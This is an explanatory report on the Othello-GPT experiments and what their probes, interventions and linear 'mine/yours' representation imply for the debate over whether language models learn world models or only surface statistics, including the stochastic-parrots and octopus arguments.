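# Othello-GPT as evidence in the debate over whether language models understand

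## The dispute and the experiment in brief

A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next item in a sequence, usually the next word or part of a word in a text. Specialists disagree about whether a network that predicts well has learned only facts about the items, such as which ones tend to follow which, or has also learned something about whatever produced them. For a text, that would mean the people, places and events behind the words. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, reports a 2022 survey in which researchers on language processing split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, still call the field deeply divided.

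Much of the argument concerns a small experiment with a board game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the game Othello, without showing it a board or stating the rules. They found that they could read the position of the discs from the network's internal numbers, and that altering those numbers changed the predicted moves to suit the altered position. People who think that prediction can teach a network about the world cite this as an example, and Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, calls it perhaps the most widely cited evidence of its kind. Their opponents regard language models as "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase for systems that stitch word forms together by probability without reference to meaning. They need either to explain the result another way or to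 show why it doesn't extend beyond the game. Researchers know exactly what process produced the moves, which they don't for text, so both sides can check any claim about the network's internal record against the true board.

(Melanie Mitchell, who has assessed the Othello evidence, is a different person from Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 parrots paper.)

### How researchers train such a network and look inside it

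Engineers call the items in a sequence tokens, and the training task next-token prediction. Given the start of a sequence, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use the example "The best pet is a", after which "dog" and "cat" should both get a substantial probability. The network then receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "dog", the penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, to make the penalty smaller.

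Nothing else counts towards the penalty, so, as Beckmann and Queloz point out, we can learn little from the objective about how a network meets it. Two networks could predict equally well by quite different methods, so measuring accuracy cannot settle the dispute.

Li and colleagues treated each game of Othello as a sentence and each move as a word. Othello-GPT's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. (The board has 64 squares, but the four in the centre are full from the start.) A4 is just the fourth word in the vocabulary and H6 the 58th, and nothing in the input marks any two squares as neighbours. Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million synthetic games, in which a computer picked legal moves at random, and another on a much smaller set of championship games between people. The synthetic games contain no strategy to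 imitate, so a network trained on them can do little better than spread its probability over the legal moves at each point.

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It turns each token into a list of 512 numbers and passes these lists through eight layers of computation. Each layer produces a new list for every position in the sequence, using only the lists for that position and earlier ones. A final step converts the last list into 60 scores, one per possible move. The numbers that the layers produce are called activations. They vary with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training. For each move in a game, the layers produce eight lists of 512 activations, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of these numbers.

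To find out whether activations hold particular information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. For example, they record the activations for many partial games, note whether square E6 was empty, black or white in each, and train the probe to predict the square's state from the activations alone. They then test it on games it was not trained on. A linear probe only forms weighted sums of the activations, so it succeeds only where the information is encoded in a simple form. A nonlinear probe adds a further computation and can extract more.

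That extra power is also a weakness, because the probe might work out the board itself instead of reading it from the network. If the activations were merely a compressed copy of the move list, a strong enough nonlinear probe could still compute the board from them. Melanie Mitchell notes this problem, which is why the 2022 paper did not at first impress her. One safeguard is to run the same probe on a network with random weights and see how much worse it does. Another is to test whether a linear probe is enough.

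Even a perfect probe cannot show whether the network uses the information. To test this, researchers intervene by changing the activations partway through a run. For example, if E6 holds a white disc, they alter the activations until the probe classifies it as black, let the network finish, and check whether the predicted moves are those that would be legal with a black disc on E6. Van Duijn and colleagues sort evidence into three levels: what a model does, what information its activations encode, and whether that information affects the output. They regard the third as the strongest and the hardest to obtain, partly because it requires access to a model's weights. Othello-GPT, which they call the best-known case, is small and open enough to provide all three kinds of evidence.

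### Surface statistics and world models

Li and colleagues describe surface statistics as a long list of correlations that do not reflect a causal model of the process that generated the sequence. They describe a world model as an understandable model of that process. Kenneth Li, the paper's first author, gives examples of surface statistics in a 2023 essay for the online magazine The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*: some openings are more common than others, and the names of corner squares tend to turn up late in a game. A network could store many such facts without recording where the discs are, whereas a network with a world model would keep track of the board and derive the legal moves from it.

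An example from outside the game shows why the difference matters. Melanie Mitchell describes a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on pictures like those in its training data. Its developers then noticed that it was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because photographs with rulers in their data more often showed malignant lesions. This correlation had nothing to do with disease. A system that depends on such correlations can look competent as long as new cases resemble the old ones, but it may fail abruptly when they don't.

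The contrast between the two labels is not always clear. A network might hold many rules about parts of the board, each only roughly right, that together give the correct position nearly every time. Part of the dispute is whether that counts as a world model.

### The rules of Othello

Two players, Black and White, share 64 discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, with matching colours diagonally opposite, and Black moves first. According to the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player moves by placing a disc, own colour up, so that it traps at least one enemy disc. One or more enemy discs are trapped when they fill a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The player must flip every trapped disc,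 in all directions. Only lines that start at the new disc count, so a disc that a flip leaves between two enemy discs stays as it is.

A player who has no legal move loses the turn, and a player who has one must take it. Discs never move to another square. The game ends when neither side can move, sometimes with squares still empty, and the player with more discs wins. (Readers who come to the subject through Li's essay will find there that each move must flip "more than one" disc. One is enough, and the first move of every game flips exactly one.)

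*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reduces the legality of a move to three conditions: the square is empty, the disc traps at least one opposing disc, and it is that player's turn. Earlier moves affect these conditions only through their effect on the board.

A move list names only the squares where players put discs. It does not record which discs flipped, what colour they are, or whose turn it was, but it determines all of these, as the first three moves of a game show. In the labelling that Li and colleagues use, Black starts on D4 and E5 and White on E4 and D5. A list might begin E3, D3, C4.

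| Move | Player | Disc that flips | D4 afterwards | E4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | black | white |
| E3 | Black | E4 | black | black |
| D3 | White | D4 | white | black |
| C4 | Black | D4 | black | black |

The disc on D4 has changed colour twice, though D4 is not in the list of moves and never can be, since the centre squares are filled before play begins. Anyone who knows the rules can work this out by going through the moves in order. Let sₜ be the board after move t together with the player whose turn it is, and let mₜ be the move itself. The rules are then a fixed function F with sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, mₜ). Since the starting position s₀ is always the same, the list m₁, …, mₜ determines sₜ. This holds even when turns are skipped, because a player must pass when there is no legal move and cannot pass otherwise, so passes can be worked out from the board.

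A square outside the centre is occupied if its name has already appeared in the list, which is easy to check. The colour of its disc is harder to work out, because it depends on everything that has happened since then along the lines through the square. Li and colleagues note that the colour is in general a nonlinear function of the moves, although a short program can compute it. Different move lists can lead to the same board, so the list cannot always be recovered from the board.

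To predict which moves are legal, a network needs to know only the current board and whose turn it is, and it can ignore the rest of the history. Tracking the board would therefore be an efficient way to do the task, which makes it plausible that training would produce it. But the input already contains this information in a scrambled form, so finding it in the activations matters only if the network has put it into a more usable form and relies on it to choose moves.

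### Four points of dispute

Few people now dispute that researchers can decode the board from Othello-GPT or that interventions change its predictions. The disagreement is over four questions about what these findings imply.

1. What is a world model? Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, say they have watched heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. Their own definition asks for a simple function that recovers the state of the world from the activations, plus some conditions to exclude trivial cases. It does not ask that the network be able to simulate what would happen next. Melanie Mitchell expects more, including that the model be abstract and easy to use for answering new questions. A network can meet the first standard and fail the second.

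2. Is Othello-GPT's model of the game coherent? If two move lists lead to the same position, exactly the same continuations are legal after both, and a network with a sound model should treat them alike. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that a network can name valid next moves almost without fail and still do badly on tests of this kind. The opposite mistake is possible too. Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a network trained on routes through Manhattan and argues that its errors had made it appear to lack a map that it in fact possessed.

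3. Does keeping track of a board amount to understanding? The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng went from the Othello result to the conclusion that language models build world models, and from there to a qualified claim that they understand. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT has a representation of the board and uses it, but objects that calling this a world model does not by itself justify the further step. Part of the difficulty is that understanding may come in several kinds. Beckmann and Queloz separate a grasp of concepts, of the current state of the world, and of general principles, and a network could have one of these without the others.

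4. Does the result carry over to models trained on text? Othello has a vocabulary of 60 words, rules that fit on a page, and a state that the moves determine completely. A text leaves most of the situation it describes unstated, and no one can write out the full state of the world behind it to compare with a model's activations. Li and colleagues left the extension to natural language for future work. Someone may therefore accept every claim about Othello-GPT and still hold that text-trained models learn only surface statistics.

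## The view that language models learn only the form of language

The argument that text-trained models learn only surface statistics is more careful than the phrase "stochastic parrots" suggests. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, published it in 2020 in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They argue that a model can't learn meaning from text alone because the text doesn't contain it. Bender told TIME that it would be "expecting magic" to think a machine-learning system could learn "stuff that's not in its training data".

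### Form, meaning and an octopus

Bender and Koller define form as whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across or bring about, and it concerns something outside language. For example, a person who says "Open the window" has an actual window in mind. They define meaning as the relation between form and intent, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i.

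They also allow for a standing meaning, which an expression keeps across contexts. The standing meaning of "It's cold in here" is a statement about temperature, but the speaker may intend for someone to shut the window. A listener works out the standing meaning from knowledge of the language, then infers the intent from the situation and a guess at the speaker's state of mind. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates this to the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice, which separates linguistic meaning from speaker meaning.

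Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and the intents behind them. The training data for next-token prediction contain expressions, but not the intents or the things those intents concern, so a learner cannot work out which intent goes with which expression. More text would not help, because it would add only more expressions. Bender and Koller limit this conclusion to systems trained purely to predict strings, and accept that a system with other data, such as pictures paired with descriptions, might learn some meaning.

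In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and exchange messages over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but is extremely good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, O can predict very accurately how B will answer A. O also notices which words appear in similar contexts and may treat them as interchangeable. But O has never encountered a coconut or a rope, and could not pick either out from a row of objects.

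Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O manages small talk well because much of it follows patterns O has encountered many times. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks how it turned out. O cannot build one and does not know what the words in the instructions refer to. A reply such as "Cool idea, great job!" may still satisfy A, but Bender and Koller stress that it is then A who makes sense of the words. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks for help making a weapon. Helping would require connecting "bear" and "stick" to the things themselves and reasoning about them, which O cannot do, so the impersonation fails.

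The story makes a better case about the coconut than about the bear. The setup implies that O could not recognise a coconut, but O might still give good advice about bears, since the cable may have carried enough talk of sticks, weapons and animals for a very good pattern-finder to put together a sensible reply. Current language models do reply sensibly to messages of this sort, although most have had other training besides predicting text.

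### What a learner provably cannot get from text

Bender and Koller also apply the argument to program code. Suppose a system trains on a vast amount of source code but never sees what a program does when it runs. Nothing in the code explains how to interpret it, so the system should be unable to tell what a new program will output. Bender and Koller raise a possible reply, that programmers leave clues. After the line x = 3, a programmer may write "assert x == 3", which states that two expressions have the same value. Programmers mostly write assertions that hold, so a learner that saw enough of them might begin to work out what the code does. Ordinary sentences can give similar clues, as when someone writes that this cat is the cat that Mary owns.

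Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much an ideal learner could learn from such clues. Their learner can name any two expressions and any context, and an oracle answers whether the expressions have the same value in that context. The researchers intend this as an upper limit on what assertions in a real body of text could reveal.

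The learner's task is to produce a representation of each expression. A second procedure, which cannot consult the oracle, must then decide from two representations whether the expressions are equal in a given context. Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of expression e in context κ, μ for the learner and δ for the second procedure. The learner succeeds on a class of languages if, for every language in the class and all valid expressions and contexts,

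⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) answers "equal".

Merrill and colleagues call this emulation. It allows no mistakes.

Their first theorem shows that assertions are enough if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that each expression has one value and keeps it wherever it validly occurs, as "2+6" is always 8 in arithmetic. To represent an expression, the learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order and stop at the first one that the oracle declares equal to it. The position of that string in the order becomes the representation. The search always ends, because it eventually reaches the expression itself. Two expressions get the same representation exactly when they have the same value.

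Variables break strong transparency because the value of x depends on what the program has assigned to it. Pronouns also break it in English. For the second theorem, Merrill and colleagues built a family of small programs around a hidden quantity M, which is either a whole number or infinity. Each program defines a function leq() that checks whether a given number n is less than M. The learner must represent leq() and the constant True well enough for the second procedure to determine in which programs they agree.

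Suppose the learner asks the oracle about n = 1, n = 10 and n = 1,000, and the answer is "equal" each time. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. The learner gets the same answers in both cases, so it produces the same representations. But for n = 1,001 the function returns True if M is infinite and False if M is 1,001, so the second procedure must be wrong in one of the two cases. If the learner asks more questions, the same problem arises at a larger number, so no algorithm can succeed on the whole family with a finite number of questions.

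This impossibility result is valid but narrow, because it depends on a hidden number with no upper limit. Merrill and colleagues note that once n has a fixed maximum, a learner can find M by binary search, in a number of questions that grows only with the logarithm of that maximum. The difficulty also isn't specific to learning from text. A person who could run the programs still couldn't tell an infinite M from a very large one after any finite number of runs, unless someone disclosed M.

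Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect the added complexity of these languages to make the problem harder. In their model the surrounding text fixes the value of every expression, whereas the reference of a word like "that" can depend on what is in the room. They also consider text by many authors with different beliefs. Here an oracle might report only whether at least one author gives two sentences the same truth value. If two authors both think the shop is shut, the oracle answers yes for "the shop is open" and "the café is open", whether both authors think the café is shut or one thinks it is open. Yet in the second case one author believes that the café is open and neither believes that the shop is. Even an unlimited number of such answers would not settle the matter.

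Neither difficulty arises in Othello. The effect of a move depends on its context, since D3 flips different discs in different games, so the language of moves is not strongly transparent. But a game has at most 60 moves, so it cannot involve an unbounded hidden number, and every game in the data follows the same rules. The second theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a network to fail at learning the board from moves.

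### The "stochastic parrot" passage

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The paper is mostly about the risks of building ever larger language models. These include environmental damage, which falls hardest on marginalised communities, and the use of poorly documented internet training data that overrepresent dominant viewpoints.

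"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that text from a language model "is not grounded in communicative intent, any model of the world ...", because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and the machine has no ability to do so. According to the paper, readers feel otherwise because they are so used to finding intent in language that they supply it themselves, but if only one side of an exchange has meaning to convey, the sense of shared meaning is an illusion. The paper defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed in ...".

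Part of this describes a mechanism, the recombination of sequences by probability, and part describes what the output lacks, which is intent and reference. "Haphazardly" also fits poorly with "according to probabilistic information", because a system that follows detailed probabilities is not haphazard in the usual sense. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that the paper made a reasonable case about the models of its time, but complains that people keep using the imprecise slogan after others have refuted the specific claims behind it.

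The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, reads the opening sentence more sympathetically, as a claim about text and what grounds it rather than a description of everything inside the system. On this reading, a language model could have a model of its own closed world, made up of its training data and internal rules, and the sentence would still be true because the text would not be grounded in the state of our world. Salvaggio thinks this holds even when a system looks up a timetable to report whether a train has left, since the timetable reaches the model as more text.

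Salvaggio does find it odd for the passage to say that the training data never included people sharing thoughts with listeners, since much of the text on the internet consists of this. He would say instead that the data preserve the words of those exchanges without the intent. He objects most to the claim that the text reflects no model of the reader, because companies now also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. That training fits the text to an imagined reader. The 2020 argument does not directly apply to it, because that argument covered only systems trained to predict strings.

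### The authors' position in 2026

Bender and Margaret Mitchell both returned to the phrase in 2026 posts, Bender in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* and Mitchell in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. As Mitchell's title reflects, the 2021 definition is of a language model, and "AI" is a much broader category. Many users of the phrase ignore this distinction. As quoted in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Mitchell says that people associate fluent language with intelligence and so infer that language models are intelligent, which is "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name". The essay answers that exposing this error may have been the 2021 authors' goal but is not an implication of their argument, and that whether language models are intelligent depends in any case on what counts as intelligence.

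In Mitchell's sense, the phrase refers to the mistake readers make when they infer intelligence from fluency. This would remain a mistake whatever researchers found inside the models, because fluency alone is weak evidence of intelligence. The argument from Othello-GPT relies on probes and interventions instead of fluency, and the network produces no fluent language.

Bender's other writing from 2026 is largely about vocabulary. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people use the term "artificial intelligence" as if it named a coherent set of technologies, and that it does not. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, advise writers to describe systems by what people build or use them to do, to credit people with agency, and to avoid grand metaphors about cognition. A writer could follow this advice when reporting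 the Othello findings, since describing the training, the probes and the interventions does not require words like "knows" or "understands". Anyone who infers understanding from the findings therefore has to argue for that inference.

### Three claims, and which of them Othello can test

People who call language models stochastic parrots may have any of three claims in mind:

(a) The models work only by patterns among words and build no representation of what lies behind them.

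(b) Whatever they build is not meaning, because nothing ties it to the world or to anyone's intent.

(c) They will therefore fail at certain tasks.

All three appear in the octopus story, where O picks up patterns, has no contact with coconuts and cannot help with the bear. But they need not occur together. A network might build a detailed representation of the process behind its data and still mean nothing by its output. One that has learned only patterns might pass every test anyone thinks to set.

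Bender and her co-authors do not seem to have discussed Othello-GPT itself, so what follows is this report's own application of their argument.

An Othello experiment can count most directly against (a), the denial that models represent anything behind the words. In its general form, (a) says that predicting sequences never leads a network to represent what produced them. One clear counterexample would refute this, and Othello-GPT may be one. The experiment might not refute the narrower claim that models trained on text represent nothing behind their words. Othello-GPT also shows that Bender's remark to TIME is ambiguous, because the move lists determine the colours of the discs but never state them. If the colours therefore count as part of the training data, a system may learn a great deal that its data never state. If they don't, Othello-GPT has learned something outside its data without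 magic.

Researchers can use Othello-GPT to test only part of (c), the prediction of failure. They can check whether it breaks down on unfamiliar games, but not whether a text-trained model will give bad advice about bears. Bender put the prediction strongly in a lecture reported by The Student Life, a college newspaper. She said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this would be wrong for Othello-GPT, which predicts legal moves far more reliably than chance. She may have meant that training rewards likely text and that likely text is only sometimes true. Othello-GPT can't be used to test this, because every game in its training data is legal, so a network that learns which moves are likely also learns which are legal, while many of the likely sentences people write are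 false.

Claim (b), that whatever a model builds isn't meaning, is the hardest for the experiment to address. If meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, it requires something that the games lack. The moves in the synthetic games were random, and the players in the championship games were trying to win rather than communicate. A finding about activations cannot supply the missing intents. Requiring meaning to be tied to the world raises a similar problem. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes the worry that, without grounding, a system's representations can have meaning only from the perspective of an outside interpreter. A critic can say this of the Othello probes, since researchers who already knew the board trained them and decided which pattern of activations stood for a black disc on E6. An intervention shows that the network uses the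 pattern, but the critic can accept that and still deny that the pattern is about a disc.

Merrill and colleagues also observe that if meaning is a matter of identifying objects in the world, an ungrounded system lacks it in a direct sense, and no theorem is needed to show this. Opponents have to challenge the definition, for instance by arguing that the right internal structure is enough for content. But the definition implies nothing about how well a model will predict, reason or advise, so a critic who relies on it alone has no grounds for expecting models to fail at these tasks.

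## The case that Othello-GPT models its world

Li and colleagues argued that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board. The network succeeds at predicting moves, and each of their experiments ruled out one way it could do this without a record of the board.

### Legal moves and memorised games

Li and colleagues tested the network on games that were not in its training data. At every step, they checked whether the move it gave the highest probability was legal. The network trained on synthetic games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The same network with its initial random weights did so 93.29% of the time, so neither luck nor the network's design explains the result. The version trained on about 112,000 championship games, rather than 20 million synthetic ones, chose an illegal move 5.17% of the time. The figures below are for the synthetic version unless stated otherwise.

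Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran the released network again on 1,000 games of random legal play. The network's first choice was illegal in 34 of 58,992 positions, or 0.06%. The error rate rose to 1.33% after a skipped turn, which the move list does not mark.

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT could be naming legal moves by repeating stored games instead of tracking a board. The original test games were new, but a new game may match an old one for many moves before it departs from it. They therefore retrained the network from scratch on 20 million games, excluding those that open with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, which removes a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02%, even though a game that opens with C5 differs from every game in that training set at the first move. Some of the same board positions may still have come up in training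 by other routes, but the network receives only moves, so it could not have looked the positions up.

This rules out memorization of whole games, but not of many shorter patterns. C5 still appears later in other games, so the model could have learned which squares tend to follow which and applied that to the missing quarter. Li and colleagues had to look at the activations to exclude this possibility.

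### Reading the board

Li et al. trained 64 nonlinear probes, one for each square, to classify the square as empty, black or white. With activations from the seventh of the eight layers, the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong 26.2% of the time on a network with random weights, which is a more demanding baseline. Such a network still carries some information about which moves have occurred, and a probe can use this to tell many occupied squares from empty ones. Training accounts for the drop from 26.2% to 1.7%.

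The error fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the last. This is roughly what one would expect if the network assembled the board over several layers and then turned it into scores for moves. In the championship version the error never fell below 9.4%. Li and colleagues retrained the probes 100 times with different random seeds, and the results varied by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

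Linear probes did much worse. Their error was 20.4% at best, compared with 27% to 29% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network recorded the board, but not in a simple linear form. They turned out to be wrong about the form, and their conclusion left the case open to criticism.

### Changing the record

To find out whether the network uses this record, Li and colleagues changed the activations for the latest move until the probe reported a different state for one chosen square. The edit repeats a small step:

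x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the list of activations, p(x) is the probe's output for those activations, and B′ is the desired board. L is a penalty that grows as p(x) gets further from B′, and α is the step size. The move list, the network's weights and the probe's weights stay the same.

One edit was not enough, because later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which the edit doesn't change. In one case Li and colleagues describe, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and it took further edits to make the change last. This suggests that the network was still computing the square's state from the moves. Editing the fourth layer and every layer after it worked best.

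Li and colleagues scored each edit by comparing the N moves that would be legal on the edited board with the network's N highest-rated moves. The score was the number of illegal moves among the network's N plus the number of legal moves left out. They ran two sets of 1,000 cases.

| Edited boards | Average errors after the edit | Average errors if the predictions had stayed as they were |
|---|---|---|
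| Reachable by legal play | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Not reachable by legal play | 0.06 | 2.59 |

Every illegal move among the N leaves out one legal move, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors per board therefore means that at most 6 boards in 100 had any error. This test is stricter than the one for legal play, which used only the network's first choice.

The unreachable boards matter because the training data contain no continuations of them for the network to reproduce. Kenneth Li's essay in The Gradient gives one example, a board with two separate blocks of discs. Whatever turns the record into moves must be general enough to handle such a board. It need not be fully general, because small parts of an unreachable board can look like parts of ordinary ones. The result is therefore compatible with the later finding of many local rules.

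### One position worked through

The opening in the earlier table begins with E3 and D3. The position after those two moves shows what a successful edit has to achieve. Letters label the rows from the top, and numbers label the columns. White holds D3, D4 and D5, Black holds E3, E4 and E5 directly below, and it is Black's turn.

Suppose an experimenter edits the record so that D4 is black instead of white. The table lists the discs each move would trap, with the black disc at the far end of the line in brackets.

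| Black's move | D4 white (the real board) | D4 black (the edited board) |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | D3 (E4) | D3 (E4) |
| C3 | D3 (E3), D4 (E5) | D3 (E3) |
| C4 | D4 (E4) | none, so illegal |
| C5 | D5 (E5), D4 (E3) | D5 (E5) |
| C6 | D5 (E4) | D5 (E4) |
| D2 | none, so illegal | D3 (D4) |
| D6 | none, so illegal | D5 (D4) |

On the real board, Black may play C2, C3, C4, C5 or C6. On the edited board, C4 is no longer legal, but D2 and D6 become legal because Black can now trap a white disc in row D between either square and the black disc on D4.

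The move list is "E3, D3" in both cases. A procedure that went from the list to the legal moves without consulting the edited record would have the same input as before and give the same five moves. A perfect memory of past games could not supply the new answer either, because no game reaches the edited board. Black cannot open with D3, so the only way to have discs on both squares after two moves is E3 followed by D3, and White's D3 always turns D4 white. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes the general point that when researchers change only the internal state and the predictions shift to suit the altered board, they have strong evidence that the network uses a stand-in for the board.

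Damage to the activations would not produce this pattern, even if changing them is bound to disturb the output somehow. D4 lies on lines that help to make C3, C4 and C5 legal, so an edit that merely spoiled what the network had computed about D4 would make it less likely to predict all three. A correct edit removes only C4, since a second line keeps each of C3 and C5 legal, and it must also raise the predictions for D2 and D6, which were illegal before. Under the scoring rule, a network unaffected by the edit would put C2 to C6 and one other square in its top six. That makes four errors, or two if the sixth square was D2 or D6.

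Li and colleagues used the same kind of edit to find which squares a prediction depends on, changing the record of one square at a time and measuring how far the probability of the network's top-ranked move fell. In the version trained on synthetic games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship version, many other squares also mattered, which makes sense for a network trained on games between people trying to win.

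### Whether the probe did the work

Melanie Mitchell raised the main objection at the time, that a nonlinear probe may itself compute the board. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, discusses the same concern in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*.

The comparison with a random network partly answers this objection, because probes of the same power failed there, but training might lead a network to keep its list of moves in a tidier form, from which the same probe could compute more. The interventions are a better answer. If the board existed only in the probe's calculations, it is hard to see why changing the activations so that the probe reads a different board should make the network predict that board's legal moves. Nanda distrusted the method, because gradient descent is powerful enough to push a network far from its normal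 way of working, but he still regarded the result as very strong evidence that the probe had found something real.

It was still unclear exactly what the probe had found. The network might store the colours of the discs in a complicated, nonlinear form, or it might store something simpler from which the probe computed the colours. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted the simpler form, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, expected the nonlinear one.

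Olah was right. Nanda noticed a neuron that seemed to respond to a white disc on one square and a black disc on its diagonal neighbour, but only on every other move. On the moves between, it responded to the same two squares with the colours swapped. This suggested that the network records each disc as "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent, rather than as black or white. (Melanie Mitchell's account counts from the player who has just moved, which only swaps the two labels.) This is a sensible approach because the rules are the same for both players, so the network can use one set of calculations for both.

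The change of labels matters because a linear probe can only form weighted sums. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then r = c × p is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Suppose the activations contain r. A black disc that never flips gives r = 1, then −1, then 1 again as the turns alternate, so r alone doesn't show whether the disc is black. Multiplying r by p recovers the colour, but no weighted sum of r and p equals their product, so only a nonlinear probe can compute it. Nanda suspects that the original probes did this, in which case the critics were partly right, because the probes did part of the computation themselves, though only the last and easiest step.

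In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested linear probes on the network that Li and colleagues had released. Probes for black, white and empty never classified more than 75% of squares correctly. Probes for "mine", "yours" and empty reached 99.6% on 1,000 games that they had not been trained on, better than the nonlinear probes had done with the black, white and empty labels.

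### How much a linear probe could find without the network's help

A linear probe is too weak to follow a chain of flips from a list of moves. It might still score well without tracking flips, since many discs never flip, or flip back, so knowing who placed a disc is often enough to tell whose it is now. Garg measured how well this works by training classifiers on a description of the game that gives, for each square, whether anyone has played there, which player it was and how long ago, but leaves out every flip. These classifiers got about 80% of squares right without any access to the network.

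The linear probe for black and white scored 74% in Garg's test, below what placement information alone provides, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network had computed any flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99%, which Garg calculated as 92% of the possible improvement over the placement baseline. When he gave a linear classifier the activations as well as the placement information, accuracy did not improve for black and white but rose by 18 percentage points for "mine" and "yours".

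Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white did less well than the 2022 paper suggests. It scored 89%, only 45% of the possible improvement over the 80% baseline. Garg treats his scores as lower bounds because he trained his probes on fewer positions than Li and colleagues did. He also notes that a baseline with some rough rules for guessing flips would score above 80%, so less of the probe's accuracy could be credited to the network. The result therefore rules out the idea that the probe reads only who placed each disc, but leaves open whether the network works out the flips exactly or approximates them.

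Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested whether the network stores the board state in more than one place. They trained a linear probe to read the board from one layer's activations, and it was 99.4% accurate. They then removed the directions the probe relied on and trained a new probe on the remaining activations. It was 33% accurate, no better than guessing among three answers. The first probe had therefore found the only linear record of the board in that layer, although this test could not have detected a second, nonlinear copy.

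### Editing by addition

If the record is linear, it should be easy to edit, which gave Nanda and colleagues a second test of their interpretation. For each square, the linear probes define directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty", each a list of 512 numbers. The researchers added a multiple of the relevant direction to the activations at each layer instead of running many rounds of gradient descent. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, for example, they added the "mine" direction for that square.

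Across 1,000 cases, adding a single vector to the activations to flip a disc's colour gave an average error of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the older method, which used gradient descent, and 2.72 when the activations were left alone. The simpler method worked at least as well, and its result is harder to dismiss because it leaves much less room than gradient descent for finding an arbitrary change that happens to produce the desired output.

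Nanda's first attempts at such edits were rougher. He tried only a handful of cases, had to adjust the strength of the edit by hand, and found that newly legal moves usually received lower scores than moves that had been legal all along. Changing two squares at once worked less reliably than changing one. He attributed some of this to dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. The benchmark of 1,000 cases measures whether the right moves rank highest, not whether their probabilities are equal, so it doesn't show whether newly legal moves still score lower.

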